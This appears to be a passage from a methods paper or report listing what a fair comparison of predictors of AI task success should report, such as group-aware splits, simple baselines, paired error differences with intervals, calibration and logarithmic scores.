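Hoessly advises medical researchers to compare models only within the same population and to report calibration and practical usefulness alongside the Brier score. For predictors of AI success, a sound comparison reports:

- the number of held-out instances, the number of groups they form, and whether the split kept each group together;
- the score of the past average and of the best simple alternative, such as category averages, with any average taken from the test set labelled as hindsight;
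- the mean paired difference in squared error, with a 95% interval that allows for the groups;
- the information each predictor used, including other systems' results on the test instances;
- calibration and resolution separately, if the test set is large enough to keep the bias in these estimates small;
- the losses over the thresholds that matter to the intended users, with the range fixed in advance;
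- where failures are rare, how many the test set contains, and the logarithmic score with any cap on the forecasts.
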